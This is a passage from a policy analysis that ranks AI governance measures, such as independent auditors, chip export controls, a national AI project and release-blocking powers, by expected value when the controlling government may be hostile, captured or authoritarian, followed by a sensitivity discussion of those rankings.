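| FINRA-style body | 6 | −1 | −1 | −10 | Industry pays and the president supervises |
| Independent standards and auditors | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | The president inherits almost nothing |
| Registry of computing facilities | 3 | 1 | 1 | −6 | It shows a ruler what to seize |
| Chip export controls | 4 | 1 | 1 | −2 | Similar powers already exist |
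| Monitoring built into chips | 5 | −1 | 1 | −20 | It could become mass surveillance |
| National AI project | 15 | −10 | −5 | −100 | Nobody outside could refuse |
| International enforcement body | 10 | 3 | 2 | −15 | Other members can resist, if the rules let them |
| Limits on government AI use | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | They matter most when rulers want to break them |
| Whistleblower protection and court access | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | They expose abuse while courts still work |

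The earlier ranges for a federal institution's first ten years were 10% to 30% for a hostile administration, 5% to 25% for a captured agency and 3% to 18% for an authoritarian successor. The next table gives each goal's expected value at the low end of all three ranges, near the middle (20%, 15% and 10%), and at the high end. It leaves out the international body, which many governments would control.

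| Goal | Controller ignored | Low | Middle | High | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent standards and auditors | 5 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.8 | Rises |
| Public testing institute | 6 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 1.9 | Rises if it must publish |
| Narrow power to block releases | 8 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 0.2 | Depends on the courts |
| Disclosure and incident laws | 4 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 | Rises |
| Whistleblower protection and court access | 2 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 | Rises |
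| Chip export controls | 4 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 | Rises slightly |
| Limits on government AI use | 1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.8 | Rises |
| Broad power to block releases | 10 | 7.0 | 2.0 | −3.4 | Falls |
| FINRA-style body | 6 | 4.5 | 2.0 | −0.7 | Falls |
| Registry of computing facilities | 3 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 | Little change |
| Monitoring built into chips | 5 | 3.5 | 0.7 | −2.3 | Falls |
| National AI project | 15 | 8.1 | −4.5 | −18.2 | Falls furthest |

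At the low estimates, the order is almost the same as when the planner ignores the controller. At the high estimates, the order is nearly reversed, and the national project and the broad blocking power rank lowest.

The national project's value is the most sensitive to the probabilities. If the chances of a hostile administration and a captured agency stay at their low values, the project is worth more than the narrow blocking power only while the probability of an authoritarian successor is below about 5%, and it does net harm above 10%. The project might also make such a successor more likely. If it raised that probability from 3% to 6%, its value would fall from 8.1 to 4.6, below the testing institute's. These figures exclude anything else an authoritarian government would do to the country.

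Other ratings depend more on the scores. The broad blocking power might add only 5 units of harm under an authoritarian successor, instead of 30, if courts let presidents do most of the same damage with existing laws. Its middle value would then rise from 2.0 to 4.5, the highest in the table. The narrow power's middle value would drop from 3.3 to 1.5 if judges read its four risks so loosely that it did as much harm as the broad power under that successor.

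The auditors lead at the middle estimate because a hostile president could do little to them. If the president could make their work worthless by withdrawing recognition, their value would fall to 2.9, behind the testing institute and the narrow blocking power. A law that forced the testing institute to publish might raise its score under a hostile administration from 2 to 4. That change alone would bring its value to about 4.0, ahead of the auditors.
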